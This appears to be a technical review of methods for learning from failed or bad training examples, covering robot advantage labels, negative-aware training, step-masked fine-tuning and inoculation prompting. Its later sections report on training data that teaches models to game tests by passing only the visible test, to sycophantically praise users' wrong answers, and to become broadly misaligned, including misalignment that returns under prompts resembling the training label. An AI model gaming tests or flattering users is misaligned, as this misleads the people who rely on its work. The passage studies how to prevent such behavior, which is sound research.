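With $N = 50$, an action gets a high advantage if, 50 steps later, the robot is closer to finishing than the value function predicted. Luck within those 50 steps still affects the estimate, but later luck does not, because $V(o_{t+N})$ averages over what usually happens next. During pretraining, Amin and colleagues used a simpler estimate that adds up the actual rewards to the end of the attempt, which they acknowledge is noisier. In the example with actions A and B, this estimate would give a lucky A an advantage of +8 and every B an advantage of +1. A strict threshold would then label only the lucky A's as positive, and the original problem would return.

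The label is ordinary text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", placed after the command and before the actions. The researchers leave it out 30 percent of the time so they can also use guidance. They usually set the threshold so that about 40 percent of the robot's new data is positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy already succeeded most of the time but was slow, they lowered the share to about 10 percent. They always label an operator's corrections positive, on the assumption that experts make good ones.

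In one stage, before the robot practices a task, the model trains on human demonstrations of it without negative labels. Amin and colleagues found that marking all the demonstrations as positive worked slightly better than using the computed labels. This makes the stage equivalent to SFT. The result suggests that separating better from worse actions may help little when nearly all the data is good.

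Amin and colleagues chose labels over two alternatives. Policy-gradient methods need the probability of each action, which is hard to compute for a network that generates movements from random noise. Advantage-weighted regression, which Frans and colleagues also used as a baseline, multiplies each action's weight by $\exp(\hat A/\beta)$, where $\beta$ sets how selective the method is. An action with an advantage of $-3\beta$ gets only 5 percent of the weight of an average one. Amin and colleagues reject this method as a kind of filtered imitation because it discards or nearly ignores much of the data, and they wanted the robot to learn from its poor attempts as well.

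The full method more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour on two hard tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success was above 90 percent on every task except the varied laundry. These gains are relative to the model before practice, so they include the effects of the new data and the operators' corrections. The robot also improved without corrections. After two rounds of 300 attempts each, it successfully folded 50 percent more T-shirts and shorts per hour. In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position where it often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it succeeded 97 percent of the time.

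Amin and colleagues then compared the ways of using the advantages on the same robot data. On T-shirts and shorts, conditioning produced by far the most successful folds per hour. Advantage-weighted regression reached a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly. PPO needed very small updates to stay stable and didn't perform well. Both struggled to improve on the policy from before the robot's practice, even though they benefited slightly from data collected by RECAP's better policies.

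This is the best evidence so far that conditioning can beat a soft form of filtering on a real robot, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The weighted regression started from a model pretrained without advantage labels, so part of RECAP's lead could come from its pretraining. The comparison also had no baseline that used SFT on only the positively labeled actions. On this task, that baseline would have imitated the best tenth of the data at full weight, and the resulting policy might also have been fast.

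### How should the label be computed and supplied?

Two robot papers from October 2026 build on RECAP. *ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the label can lose its effect either because it is wrong or because the part of the network that produces the movements fails to respond to it.

RECAP can assign wrong labels because it first calculates a number and then converts it into a label. If the value function slightly overestimates progress at one moment and underestimates it at another, the difference can fall on the wrong side of the threshold. ALIGN uses a classifier that predicts the label directly from two moments, 50 frames apart, in the same attempt. The classifier learns from ordinary demonstrations, in which later frames normally show more progress, and a pair counts as positive if the second frame comes more than 30 frames after the first. On new recordings of a bowl-stacking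 task, in which people had marked the mistakes, the classifier recognized 79.2 percent of the good frames, compared with 71.1 percent for RECAP-style labels. Precision, the share of positive labels that were correct, was about the same for both.

The second problem is that a label in the prompt has to pass through the language part of the model before it can affect the movements. ALIGN instead feeds the label into every layer of the network that generates the movements, where it adjusts the strength of that layer's signals. Wang and colleagues tested both changes on stacking bowls and hanging up a key. They trained on 100 standard demonstrations and 100 that included deliberate mistakes and recoveries, and measured success in 30 attempts.

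| Training method | Bowl stacking (percent) | Key hanging (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the standard demonstrations | 46.7 | 6.7 |
| SFT on all demonstrations, no labels | 50.0 | 3.3 |
| Labels in the style of RECAP, in the prompt | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| Labels from the classifier, in the prompt | 70.0 | 40.0 |
| Labels from the classifier, in every action layer | 90.0 | 56.7 |

The first two rows also serve as filtering baselines. Every demonstration eventually succeeded, so a filter on the final outcome would have kept them all, while a filter that rejected any attempt with a mistake would have kept only the standard ones. The best conditioned policy did far better than either baseline. This shows that labels on short stretches of behavior are more useful than a decision about the whole attempt, but not that the bad stretches helped. Wang and colleagues point out that a filter could use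 the same classifier to keep the recoveries and discard the mistakes, but their results table doesn't include one.

Each policy had only 30 attempts, so the improvement from 70 to 90 percent on bowl stacking is six more successes, and the exact gains are uncertain. The ranking of the two routes is more credible because other evidence supports it. When Wang and colleagues changed only the label, the predicted movement changed more clearly and consistently if the label entered through the action layers rather than the prompt. Zhou and Levine had also found that robots responded only weakly to advantage labels. Robots could respond weakly to ordinary commands too. A single policy trained on three tasks never unscrewed a bottle cap when only the prompt named the task, but it succeeded 73.3 percent of the time when the action layers also received the task's category.

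More detailed labels didn't help. A version with three labels (moving forward, standing still and moving backward) scored 86.7 percent on bowl stacking and only 33.3 percent on key hanging.

In *Value as Memory*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) focus on keeping the value function up to date. RECAP collects a large batch of robot attempts before the next round of training, so the labels can reflect how an older policy behaved. Yu and colleagues instead update the policy and the value function together in many short rounds, labeling each new batch with the latest value function. With the same amount of data and the same number of training steps, many short rounds raised the success rate by an average of 32.8 percentage points over three tasks, compared with a few long rounds. On box assembly, they compared 16 short rounds with 2 long ones.

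The policy also receives the value function's recent predictions as an input, alongside the advantage label. The predictions describe how the attempt is going, while the label specifies how good the next action should be. The predictions help when two situations look alike but call for different actions. For example, a half-folded shirt might be on its way to completion or might have just come undone, and a falling value indicates that it has come undone.

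| Success rate (percent) | Box assembly | Laundry folding | Toy bus assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent updates and recent values as input | 96.7 | 88.9 | 76.7 |
| Frequent updates only | 81.7 | 48.9 | 43.3 |
| RECAP | 71.7 | 64.4 | 43.3 |

Without the extra input, frequent updates did no better than RECAP on average, although RECAP received additional rounds with human corrections in this comparison to make up for a training stage it lacked. All three policies train on labeled actions, so the table compares ways of conditioning and does not test filtering. Yu and colleagues also replaced the value function in their finished system with an earlier version trained only on demonstrations, leaving the policy unchanged. Success fell to 80.0 percent on the boxes, 71.1 percent on laundry and 40.0 percent on the toy bus.

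## When do failed samples add information?

A failed sample can supply correct steps, a comparison that reveals where an attempt went wrong, or practice on a prompt that has no successful sample. In the pen example, answer D supplies a correct first step, and comparing it with answer A shows that the multiplication determines the result. If every answer to the question had failed, the failed answers, including D, would have been the only training material for it. Experiments with language models give good evidence that failures provide useful steps and comparisons, but much less evidence that they help with unsolved prompts. Only some of these experiments labeled the failures, while others removed the bad steps or used negative gradients.

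### Failed attempts with a label

*Learning From Failure* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested labels on agents, which are language models that work in several turns and use tools such as a calculator or a search engine. GPT-3.5 attempted about 7,000 GSM8K training problems three times each, which produced around 9,000 successful and 12,000 failed trajectories. The researchers added a sentence to each question asking for a solution that "correctly" or "incorrectly" answers it, depending on whether the attempt had succeeded. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-Chat models on these trajectories and always asked for a correct solution at test time. They call this method negative-aware training.

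One experiment compared training on a labeled mixture of successes and failures with training on the successes alone and with training on the same mixture without labels. The unlabeled version separates the effect of the failures from the effect of the labels. Each mixture contained 10,000 failures.

| Average accuracy on four mathematics tests (percent) | Successes only | With unlabeled failures | With labeled failures |
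|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model, 2,000 successes | 55.9 | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| 7-billion-parameter model, 5,000 successes | 64.2 | 65.0 | 67.4 |
| 13-billion-parameter model, 2,000 successes | 65.2 | 66.5 | 67.7 |
| 13-billion-parameter model, 5,000 successes | 70.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |

The label added between 1.2 and 2.5 points in all four settings. The effect of the failures varied much more. Without labels, they raised the smaller model's score by 7.5 points when successes were few, but lowered the larger model's score by 1.7 points when successes were plentiful. Adding the label in that last setting more than offset the loss, but the net gain over filtering was only half a point.

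The successes-only baseline was weaker than it had to be. GPT-3.5 had solved about 5,000 different problems, so a developer with this data would not be limited to the 2,000 successes used in some rows. Even the rows with 5,000 successes leave out about 4,000 other correct solutions to the same problems, and Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that these would have helped. The mixture was also trained for longer. With two passes over the data in batches of 64, it had 375 updates, while the smallest successes-only run had about 63. Part of the 7.5-point gain may therefore come from longer training. The comparison between labeled and unlabeled failures doesn't have this problem, because both runs used the same trajectories.

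The wording of the label hardly mattered. Two random strings worked as well as "correct" and "incorrect" (64.0 and 63.6 percent), and so did swapping the two words (63.3 percent). The labels only had to distinguish good samples from bad ones, which is consistent with the small effect of wording in Chain of Hindsight.

Labels also helped in question answering. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.4 percent when trained on 1,000 successes, 62.4 percent when 500 unlabeled failures were added, and 65.8 percent when those failures were labeled. On HotpotQA, where the agent must combine information from several searches, the share of exactly correct answers rose only from 27.4 to 28.8 percent.

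More failures did not always help. In mathematics, accuracy rose with the number of failures up to about 11,000 and then leveled off. On HotpotQA with only 500 successes, labeled training did best with 500 failures and got worse with 1,000. Wang, Li and colleagues divided the failures into two groups by how much the wrong answer overlapped with the right one, and gave each group its own label. With these finer labels, 1,000 failures worked better than 500. A single "incorrect" label does not distinguish nearly right answers from hopeless ones, so training probably misses some of the information in the nearly right ones.

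### The correct steps in a failure

Agents trained on failures as well as successes learned some of the errors in the failures. About 4 percent of the tool calls in the successful training samples had errors, compared with about 15 percent when failures were mixed in. On GSM8K, an agent trained only on successes made errors in 3.6 percent of its tool calls, compared with 10.5 percent when unlabeled failures were added to the training data and 7.9 percent when the failures were labeled. Yet the agents trained with failures solved more problems. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that the failures taught better reasoning between tool calls, and that the labels kept the agents from copying some of the bad calls.

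They also measured how well the models predicted 100 successful trajectories outside the training data. Adding failures to 2,000 successes improved these predictions, so the failures contained some information about what makes a trajectory succeed. But even with about 12,000 failures added, the improvement leveled off well short of what adding 2,000 more successes achieved.

If the correct steps in a failed sample are the useful part, a developer could keep them and drop the rest. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) did this for software agents in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*. They checked 20 trajectories (444 steps) by hand and found that at most 24 percent of the steps in the failed ones were mistakes. An ordinary filter discards failed trajectories whole, so it would also lose the remaining steps, which make up at least three quarters of the total in those trajectories.

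Their method gives each step its own weight. If $a_t$ is the agent's step and $h_t$ is everything before it, training maximizes

$$\sum_t w_t \log p_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $w_t$ is 0 for harmful steps and 1 for all others. A harmful step stays in the context, so the model reads the mistake and learns the recovery that follows, but it doesn't learn to make the mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 acted as the critic that identified harmful steps, at a cost of 660 dollars for 5,000 trajectories.

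The training data came from a public collection of about 25,000 attempts at artificial programming tasks by a stronger model, which had failed in 61 percent of them. The researchers took 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues.

| Training data | Issues solved (percent) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.0 |
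| 5,000 failures | 28.5 |
| 5,000 failures, harmful steps left out of the loss | 29.7 |
| 5,000 successes (RFT) | 30.9 |
| All 10,000 trajectories | 28.5 |
| All 10,000, harmful steps of failures left out of the loss | 32.2 |
| All 10,000, harmful steps of both kinds left out of the loss | 29.4 |

In the second row, training on failures alone, without labels or masks, produced 90 percent of the improvement that training on the same number of successes did. Most of what the model needed to learn was evidently in the steps that successful and failed trajectories share, such as finding the right file and running the tests.

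The full method beat RFT by only 1.3 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), and it trained on twice as many trajectories. Slinko and colleagues tested each model seven times, but they appear to have trained only one model per method for the main comparison, and they found that two training runs with different random seeds differ by 1.1 points on average. Both methods solved 45.8 percent of issues at least once in seven attempts. Training on failures may have made the model more reliable on issues it could already solve, without helping it solve new ones.

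The critic was also inaccurate. It caught only 28 percent of the steps that people had marked as harmful, and 40 percent of its harmful labels were wrong. If 24 percent of the steps in failures are mistakes, leaving out the steps this critic flags reduces the share of mistakes in the training text only to about 20 percent. A better critic could improve the method. But when the steps this critic labeled harmful were also left out of successful trajectories, the score fell by 2.8 points, which is hard to explain if the labels were useful. Noise between training runs could account for some of the drop.

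This method is a finer form of filtering that never trains the model on a harmful step. The conditional version would put a good or bad token before each step, as Korbak and colleagues did with sentences and *ALIGN* did with short stretches of robot movement. Slinko and colleagues did not try it, so their results don't show whether a model would benefit from training on harmful steps labeled as bad.

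### Finding the step that made the difference

Comparing failed and successful attempts can also correct a fault in the successful ones. The solution "12 × 3 = 36. 12 pens make 4 packs. 4 × 2 = 8 euros" passes an answer check despite its useless first step, and a model trained on it learns to begin with a multiplication that may cause errors on a new question. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, call these spurious steps. They inserted such steps into a model's correct solutions and trained on the result. The new model did worse than the one that had written the solutions, although every training example still ended in the right answer.

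To find these steps, they let the model continue from different points in a solution and count how often it succeeds. Let $Q_i$ be the success rate after step $i$. The advantage of the step is then

$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}.$$

In the earlier example, the model wrote answer A 30 percent of the time, B 10 percent, C 40 percent and D 20 percent. Only A and B are correct, so its success rate on the bare question is 40 percent. After the sentence "12 pens make 4 packs", which only A and D contain, the success rate rises to 60 percent, which gives that sentence an advantage of +0.2. After D's multiplication, the success rate falls to zero, which gives that step an advantage of −0.6. This calculation locates the mistake without a human critic. It can also find a spurious step in a correct solution if the model often fails after writing that step.

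Setlur and colleagues then train with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of a preferred output $y^+$ and a rejected output $y^-$. It minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

where $p_0$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how far the model may move. The second term is a negative gradient on the rejected output.

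The effect of training depends heavily on which outputs are paired. If a developer pairs B with D, training lowers the probability of D's correct first sentence along with its mistake. If the developer pairs A with D instead, their shared first sentence cancels out of the loss, leaving only the multiplication. In the practical version of their method, the researchers cut off each failed solution after the first step with the lowest success rate and use the shortened version as the rejected output.

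They tested the method on problems and solutions that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had written in the style of GSM8K and MATH. They first fine-tuned a model on these solutions (SFT). RFT on the fine-tuned model's own correct solutions did as well as SFT with twice as many training problems, and DPO with the shortened failures did as well as SFT with about eight times as many. Ordinary DPO, which paired whole correct and incorrect solutions, did not improve on SFT.

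"Eight times" refers to the amount of data, not to accuracy. In the curves Setlur and colleagues fitted to SFT, the error rate falls as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems. Eight times as many problems would cut errors by about 27 percent on GSM8K and 10 percent on MATH. The eightfold figure does not include the compute used to sample several continuations from the steps of each failed solution.

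The method depends on accurate success rates. If the model always recovers from a spurious step on the training problems, the step looks harmless, and training may even reinforce it. The researchers showed a related limit with a toy task, finding a path through a star-shaped graph, where only the choice of branch at the center is difficult. Negative gradients helped a model that still made mistakes on the training graphs. When training started from a model that had memorized these graphs, the difficult choice no longer had a lower success rate than the others, and using the failures did not help.

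These results come from training with a negative gradient, so they don't show that a label could extract the same information. A label on a whole solution doesn't identify the wrong step. But Setlur and colleagues prove that, with ideal pairs, their method has the same best solution as advantage-weighted regression applied to single steps, which only imitates steps and never pushes their probability down. The gain may therefore come more from evaluating single steps than from the negative gradient, and a filter or label applied to each step might achieve part of it. *π*0.6* already labels single robot actions by their advantage, but Setlur and colleagues did not try the equivalent for mathematics.

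### Prompts without a good answer

Repeated sampling yields fewer and fewer new successes. In *NAT* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work on negative-aware training, GPT-3.5 solved 1,620 HotpotQA questions at the first attempt, 330 more at the second and 170 more at the third. The researchers expect that it would never solve more than about 60 percent of the questions, however many attempts it made. That estimate extrapolates far beyond three attempts, and Tong and colleagues' model eventually solved nearly every MATH problem. With a limited sampling budget, though, many prompts have only failures.

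Labeled training can use prompts that have only failed samples, while DPO and Chain of Hindsight need a success and a failure for the same prompt. Wang, Han and colleagues compared methods when there were few successes. Average mathematics accuracy was 51.0 percent for SFT on successes, 50.1 for Chain of Hindsight, 49.6 for DPO and 51.1 for PPO, compared with 54.9 for training on unlabeled failures and 55.9 for negative-aware training. Covering more prompts may explain the higher scores, but the methods also differ in their loss and in how much text they train on. The researchers never trained on failures from the unsolved problems alone, which would have isolated the effect of coverage.

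*OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) offers indirect evidence, because its bad examples are mediocre answers rather than failures. It used about 70,000 conversations that users had shared publicly, around 6,000 with GPT-4 and the rest with the weaker GPT-3.5. It labeled each conversation by the model that wrote the answers, so every GPT-4 conversation counted as good, whatever its quality. Each GPT-3.5 conversation got a tenth of the weight of a GPT-4 conversation. The table gives the average win rate of *OpenChat*'s 13-billion-parameter model against older OpenAI models on three tests. A language model judged the comparisons, and ties counted as half a win.

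| Training method | Average win rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| SFT on GPT-3.5 conversations only | 42.8 |
| SFT on all conversations | 52.7 |
| Lower weight for GPT-3.5, no label | 60.5 |
| SFT on GPT-4 conversations only | 64.5 |
| Label, equal weights | 74.0 |
| Label and lower weight for GPT-3.5 | 77.3 |

Here the label made a much larger difference than in negative-aware training. Compared with filtering, adding the GPT-3.5 conversations without labels lowered the win rate by 11.8 points, while adding them with labels raised it by 9.5. GPT-3.5 is weaker than GPT-4 and consistently different in style, and it produced more than 90% of the conversations, so a model trained without labels mostly imitates it. The label lets the model answer like GPT-4 even on the kinds of requests that only GPT-3.5 had answered.

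The exact lead over filtering is uncertain because the paper's figures for the filtered model, trained only on GPT-4 conversations, are inconsistent. Its three listed scores average 67.9, but the paper gives the average as 64.5. A misprint in the Vicuna-bench score, 84.4 instead of 74.4, would explain the difference. If the listed scores are right, the lead from adding the label alone shrinks to 6.1 points, and the labeled model loses on Vicuna-bench. Most of the lead comes from MT-bench, where the labeled model won 52.8 percent of its comparisons and the filtered model won 33.4 percent. The filtered model also trained on far less text. Wang, Cheng and colleagues found that removing some of the GPT-4 conversations did more damage than removing the same percentage of the much more numerous GPT-3.5 ones, so good examples were still more valuable.

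Another way to cover more prompts is to change the prompt to fit the answer. Answer C, "12 × 2 = 24 euros", is wrong for pens in packs of three but right for pens that cost 2 euros each. Pairing it with that question turns a failed sample into a good one. This idea, called hindsight experience replay, dates from a 2017 paper on robot control. Slinko and colleagues describe a 2025 version for language-model agents, Learn-by-interact, which cuts long trajectories into shorter ones and has a model write a suitable task for each. They point out that the new tasks can drift away from those the developer cares about. Changing the prompt also leaves the original one unsolved, so the model has to learn about it from an easier or different task.

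### Whose failures are worth keeping?

Failed samples can help or hurt depending on which model produced them. When Wang, Li and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5's failures with 10,000 from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, labeled training lowered accuracy compared with training on successes alone, from 55.9 to 52.7 percent with 2,000 successes and from 64.2 to 58.0 percent with 5,000. Yet in Setlur and colleagues' experiments, the useful failures came from the model they were training.

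The mathematics of imitation explains much of this difference. Since the probabilities of all outputs add up to one, the average of $\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over a model's own samples is zero. Splitting that average into successes, with reward $r = 1$, and failures, with $r = 0$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[(1-r)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

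The first term is the policy gradient, so the second term points in exactly the opposite direction. Training a model to imitate its own failures without a label therefore lowers its pass rate on that prompt, at least at first, while a negative gradient on the same failures raises it. A label can prevent the drop only after the model has learned to treat good and bad tokens differently.

This reasoning doesn't apply to the failures of a stronger model. The student would not have written them, and imitating them brings it closer to the stronger model, including in what that model does well. The positive results with imitation fit this pattern. GPT-3.5 was a better agent than LLaMA-2, the software trajectories came from a model much stronger than the student, and Wang, Cheng and colleagues argue that even their weaker source wrote better answers than the untrained Llama 2. Adding failures also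 helped most where successes were scarce, because plentiful successes from the same source would teach the same good steps with fewer mistakes.

A failed sample is useful for negative gradients when it contains a mistake the model is likely to make, at a step the developer can identify. Very obvious mistakes teach little because the model already avoids them. Di, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* by training a separate model to write convincing wrong solutions. They rewarded that model most for well-formed solutions with wrong answers and reasoning that looked sound. In one example, a reward model scored such a solution at 3.34, the correct solution at 3.21, and a failure from ordinary sampling at −3.13.

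Di and colleagues used these convincing wrong solutions as the rejected outputs in DPO, applied to three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters that had already gone through reinforcement learning. All three models got their best average scores with these solutions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average over seven tests rose by about two points. Di and colleagues report that none of the other kinds of failure they tried, including failures from ordinary sampling, improved all three models. This agrees with Setlur and colleagues' experiments, in which ordinary DPO did poorly, since a convincing wrong solution differs from a correct one in fewer places, which makes the comparison more specific.

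One alternative in this test was plain SFT on failed reasoning, without any correct solutions. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) had proposed it as a way to improve performance on unfamiliar kinds of tasks, but in Di and colleagues' comparison it didn't consistently help models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. None of the alternatives labeled the failures. It is hard to predict whether conditional training would also benefit from convincing failures, because they contain more sound reasoning than careless ones, but their mistakes look much like what the model should write after the good token.

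## When do labeled bad examples do harm?

Labeled bad examples do harm when the model behaves badly even without the bad label. This can happen in answers to ordinary prompts or when a user's wording resembles the label. They can also do harm when a judge mistakenly labels a bad example as good. Since October 2025, researchers have studied these problems mostly through inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction requesting the bad behavior to bad training examples. The method often reduces unwanted behavior, but in the closest comparison with filtering, training only on clean examples worked better on average when there were plenty of them.

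### A judge that is wrong one time in ten

Suppose a developer has 1,000 samples, of which 300 are good, and a judge that mislabels 10 percent of the good samples and 10 percent of the bad ones. The judge labels 270 good samples and 70 bad ones as good, so 21 percent of the "good" set is bad. That is about twice the judge's error rate, because there were more bad samples than good ones. If only 100 samples were good, the judge would label 90 good samples and 90 bad ones as good, and half of the "good" set would be bad.

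Filtering trains on the 340 samples the judge accepted, and conditional training puts the good token in front of the same 340, so the judge's errors lead both methods to train the model toward a distribution with 21 percent bad outputs. A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's. Keeping only the samples that pass both checks then leaves 243 good and 7 bad, or about 3 percent bad. But if the judge always accepts the same convincing mistakes, all 70 bad samples pass again.

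In conditional training, the model may also respond only weakly to the label. If it ignores the label, it reproduces the whole dataset, and 70 percent of its outputs are bad. If its outputs fall halfway between the full dataset and the "good" set, about 45 percent are bad. This happened to some extent in negative-aware training, where the labels stopped agents from copying some of the bad tool calls in the failures, but not all of them.

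### Asking for the bad behavior during training

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) proposed inoculation prompting at the same time, in two papers that are both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. The method has four steps:

1. Write an instruction that asks for the bad behavior.
2. Add it to the prompts of the training examples, and leave the outputs as they are.
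3. Fine-tune the model with ordinary SFT.
4. Leave the instruction out when the model is in use.

In the pen example, a developer could add the instruction "Treat the pack price as the price of one pen" to the question and train on answer C, "12 × 2 = 24 euros". Answer C then follows the prompt, so training on it is less likely to teach the model to misread ordinary questions.

Inoculation prompting lets users write ordinary prompts, because the developer requests good behavior by leaving the label out rather than by adding a good token, as with control tokens. But it only works if the model treats all those prompts as different from the label. The developer also doesn't need to evaluate each sample. They can put one instruction in front of an entire dataset, as long as they know in advance which bad behavior the data teaches.

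### What the first experiments found

Wichers and colleagues tested four kinds of training data, each of which taught a useful skill along with a bad habit.

| Model | Training data | Result with inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2, 7B (base) | Programs written to pass the one visible test and fail others | More correct programs and fewer that pass only the visible test |
| Llama 3, 8B | Restaurant reviews in which a mention of ambiance always goes with a high rating | The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to this false pattern |
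| Gemma, 2B | Math problems in which the user's proposed answer is always right and the model praises it | Most instructions saying the user was right reduced agreement with wrong answers, usually at a small cost in accuracy |
| Qwen 2, 7B (base) | 24,000 persuasive but toxic replies from Reddit | Four of five instructions reduced toxicity, and the replies became slightly more persuasive |

For two of the four instructions in the first row, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before, even though every training example was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues think the cheats still taught it Python syntax and how to follow instructions.

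They also found that instructions that brought out the bad behavior more strongly before training protected better. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the toxic replies, and 0.57 for both the math problems and a version of the programming task with another model, Mixtral. The pattern did not hold for Qwen 2 on the programming task because none of the instructions made it cheat before training. Small changes in wording could also matter a lot. On the math problems, an instruction to "behave as if" the user's answer is correct became much less effective when "behave" was changed to "respond".

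Tan and colleagues showed that the protection can be selective. They rewrote correct solutions to GSM8K problems in Spanish and in capital letters, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. When every training prompt said that the model always speaks Spanish, the model later answered ordinary prompts in English but still often used capitals. In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model trained without the instruction used Spanish about 60 percent of the time, while one trained with the instruction on only the Spanish half never did. This test is close to conditional training, because the instruction separates two kinds of examples in one dataset.

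Tan and colleagues then studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. An instruction that described the model as malicious almost completely prevented this spread for three datasets. But when the instruction was absent, the models still showed the narrow behavior they were trained on, such as writing insecure code. Tan and colleagues suggest that this was because the instruction described malice in general and not the specific behavior.

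Neither paper's main experiments include a filtered baseline, trained on only the good part of the same dataset. Wichers and colleagues trained reference models on clean data, and Tan and colleagues used harmless control datasets, but these comparisons show the effect of better data rather than of filtering the existing data. In many of the tests, every example contains the bad behavior, so filtering would leave nothing to train on. In the test with Spanish and French, keeping only the French half would presumably have worked just as well.

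### Why stronger instructions protect better

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad behavior less surprising, so training has less to change. Suppose a model gives a bad token a probability of 0.05 after the plain prompt and 0.9 after the instruction. The instruction reduces the loss on that token from 3.0 to 0.11. Training pushes up the logit of a token with probability $p$ in proportion to $1-p$, which here falls from 0.95 to 0.1. An instruction that doesn't raise the token's probability doesn't reduce this push.

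This also explains why the instruction's meaning matters, even though random strings worked as labels in negative-aware training. There, the model could learn what each string meant by comparing successes with failures. When every example has the same instruction, the model has nothing to compare and must already understand it. Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching a model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. Telling the model during training that it was Bob then protected about as well as mentioning Spanish directly. The same approach worked less well for a character who wrote in capitals.

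In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) examined the mechanism by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on malicious answers. The trained model's answers scored 91.7 out of 100 for malice without protection, and 31.6 when each training example had one of three inoculation prompts. Before training, these prompts lowered the average loss per token on the malicious answers from 3.70 to 3.36. Neutral prompts, which raised the loss to 3.83, gave almost no protection.

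Grant and colleagues then examined a direction in the network's internal signals that corresponds to malice. Training normally pushes the signals along this direction, and the inoculation prompts reduced that push nearly to zero. But when they completely removed the part of the training signal that causes the push, the prompts protected just as well as before, so the smaller push can't fully explain the protection.

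Inoculation prompting is also better at preventing a behavior than at removing it. Grant and colleagues started from a model that already scored 34.3 for malice and trained it further with a single inoculation prompt. Its score fell by 8.7 points on average, only 4.8 points more than after the same training without the prompt.

### Bad behavior can return under similar prompts

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in production reinforcement learning (cited in Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Inoculation Adapters*). But a model can pass standard tests and still misbehave in contexts those tests don't cover.

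In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on three bad datasets with inoculation prompts. The models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when given the inoculation prompt again or harmless prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues had already noticed one such case. The problem shrank but didn't disappear when the model had written the training answers itself or when the answers included written reasoning.

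A prompt with the opposite meaning often has the same topic and sentence structure as the label. If every training example has the label, nothing in the data shows that a similar prompt should lead to good behavior.

Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, without adding any labels. This experiment doesn't test explicit labels, but it shows that the format of bad examples can act as an accidental label. Even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, less than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. When a prompt asked for answers in a format resembling code, 25.0 percent were misaligned. Misalignment still appeared in that format when only 5 percent of the data was insecure code, so a filter that misses a few bad examples could leave the same problem.

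### Good behavior can depend on the label too

Bad examples are worth keeping only if the model can still use what it learned from them when the label is absent. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested this on six tasks, each with a desired and an undesired behavior. For example, one task taught financial vocabulary along with reckless financial advice, and another taught French along with capital letters. Both behaviors appeared in 95 percent of the training examples. The other 5 percent were clean examples, which showed only the desired behavior.

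Ordinary inoculation prompting weakened the desired behavior on five of the six tasks, compared with SFT on the same data. The largest drop was in statements of confidence, whose score fell from 83.4 to 67.9 on a 100-point scale. Grant and colleagues similarly found that a single fixed prompt gave the strongest protection against malice but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals, a harmless habit in the same data.

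In the French task, a label could completely hold back useful behavior. In one version, 90 percent of the training answers were in French and in capitals, and their prompts had a label asking for capitals. The other 10 percent had ordinary prompts. When the answers to those prompts were in French with normal capitalization, the model scored 68.8 out of 100 for using French on ordinary prompts. When they were in neither French nor capitals, it scored 2.1, the same as before training, probably because they taught the model to use French only with the label.

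The undesired behavior often persisted despite inoculation. On the three tasks with dangerous advice, ordinary inoculation left harm scores of 58 to 77 out of 100 under a standard prompt, compared with 82 to 95 without inoculation and 8 to 23 before any fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment fell more sharply, from 76.0 to 28.5 percent of answers on the financial task. As in Tan and colleagues' experiments, the instruction reduced the broad spread of bad behavior more than it reduced the specific behavior in the data.

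### Replacing the instruction with removable weights

Riché and colleagues replace the written instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the network. They first train one adapter on examples of the bad behavior alone. Then they freeze it and train a second adapter on the mixed data. Because the first adapter already produces the bad behavior, training pushes the second less toward learning it. The developer removes the first adapter before deploying the model.

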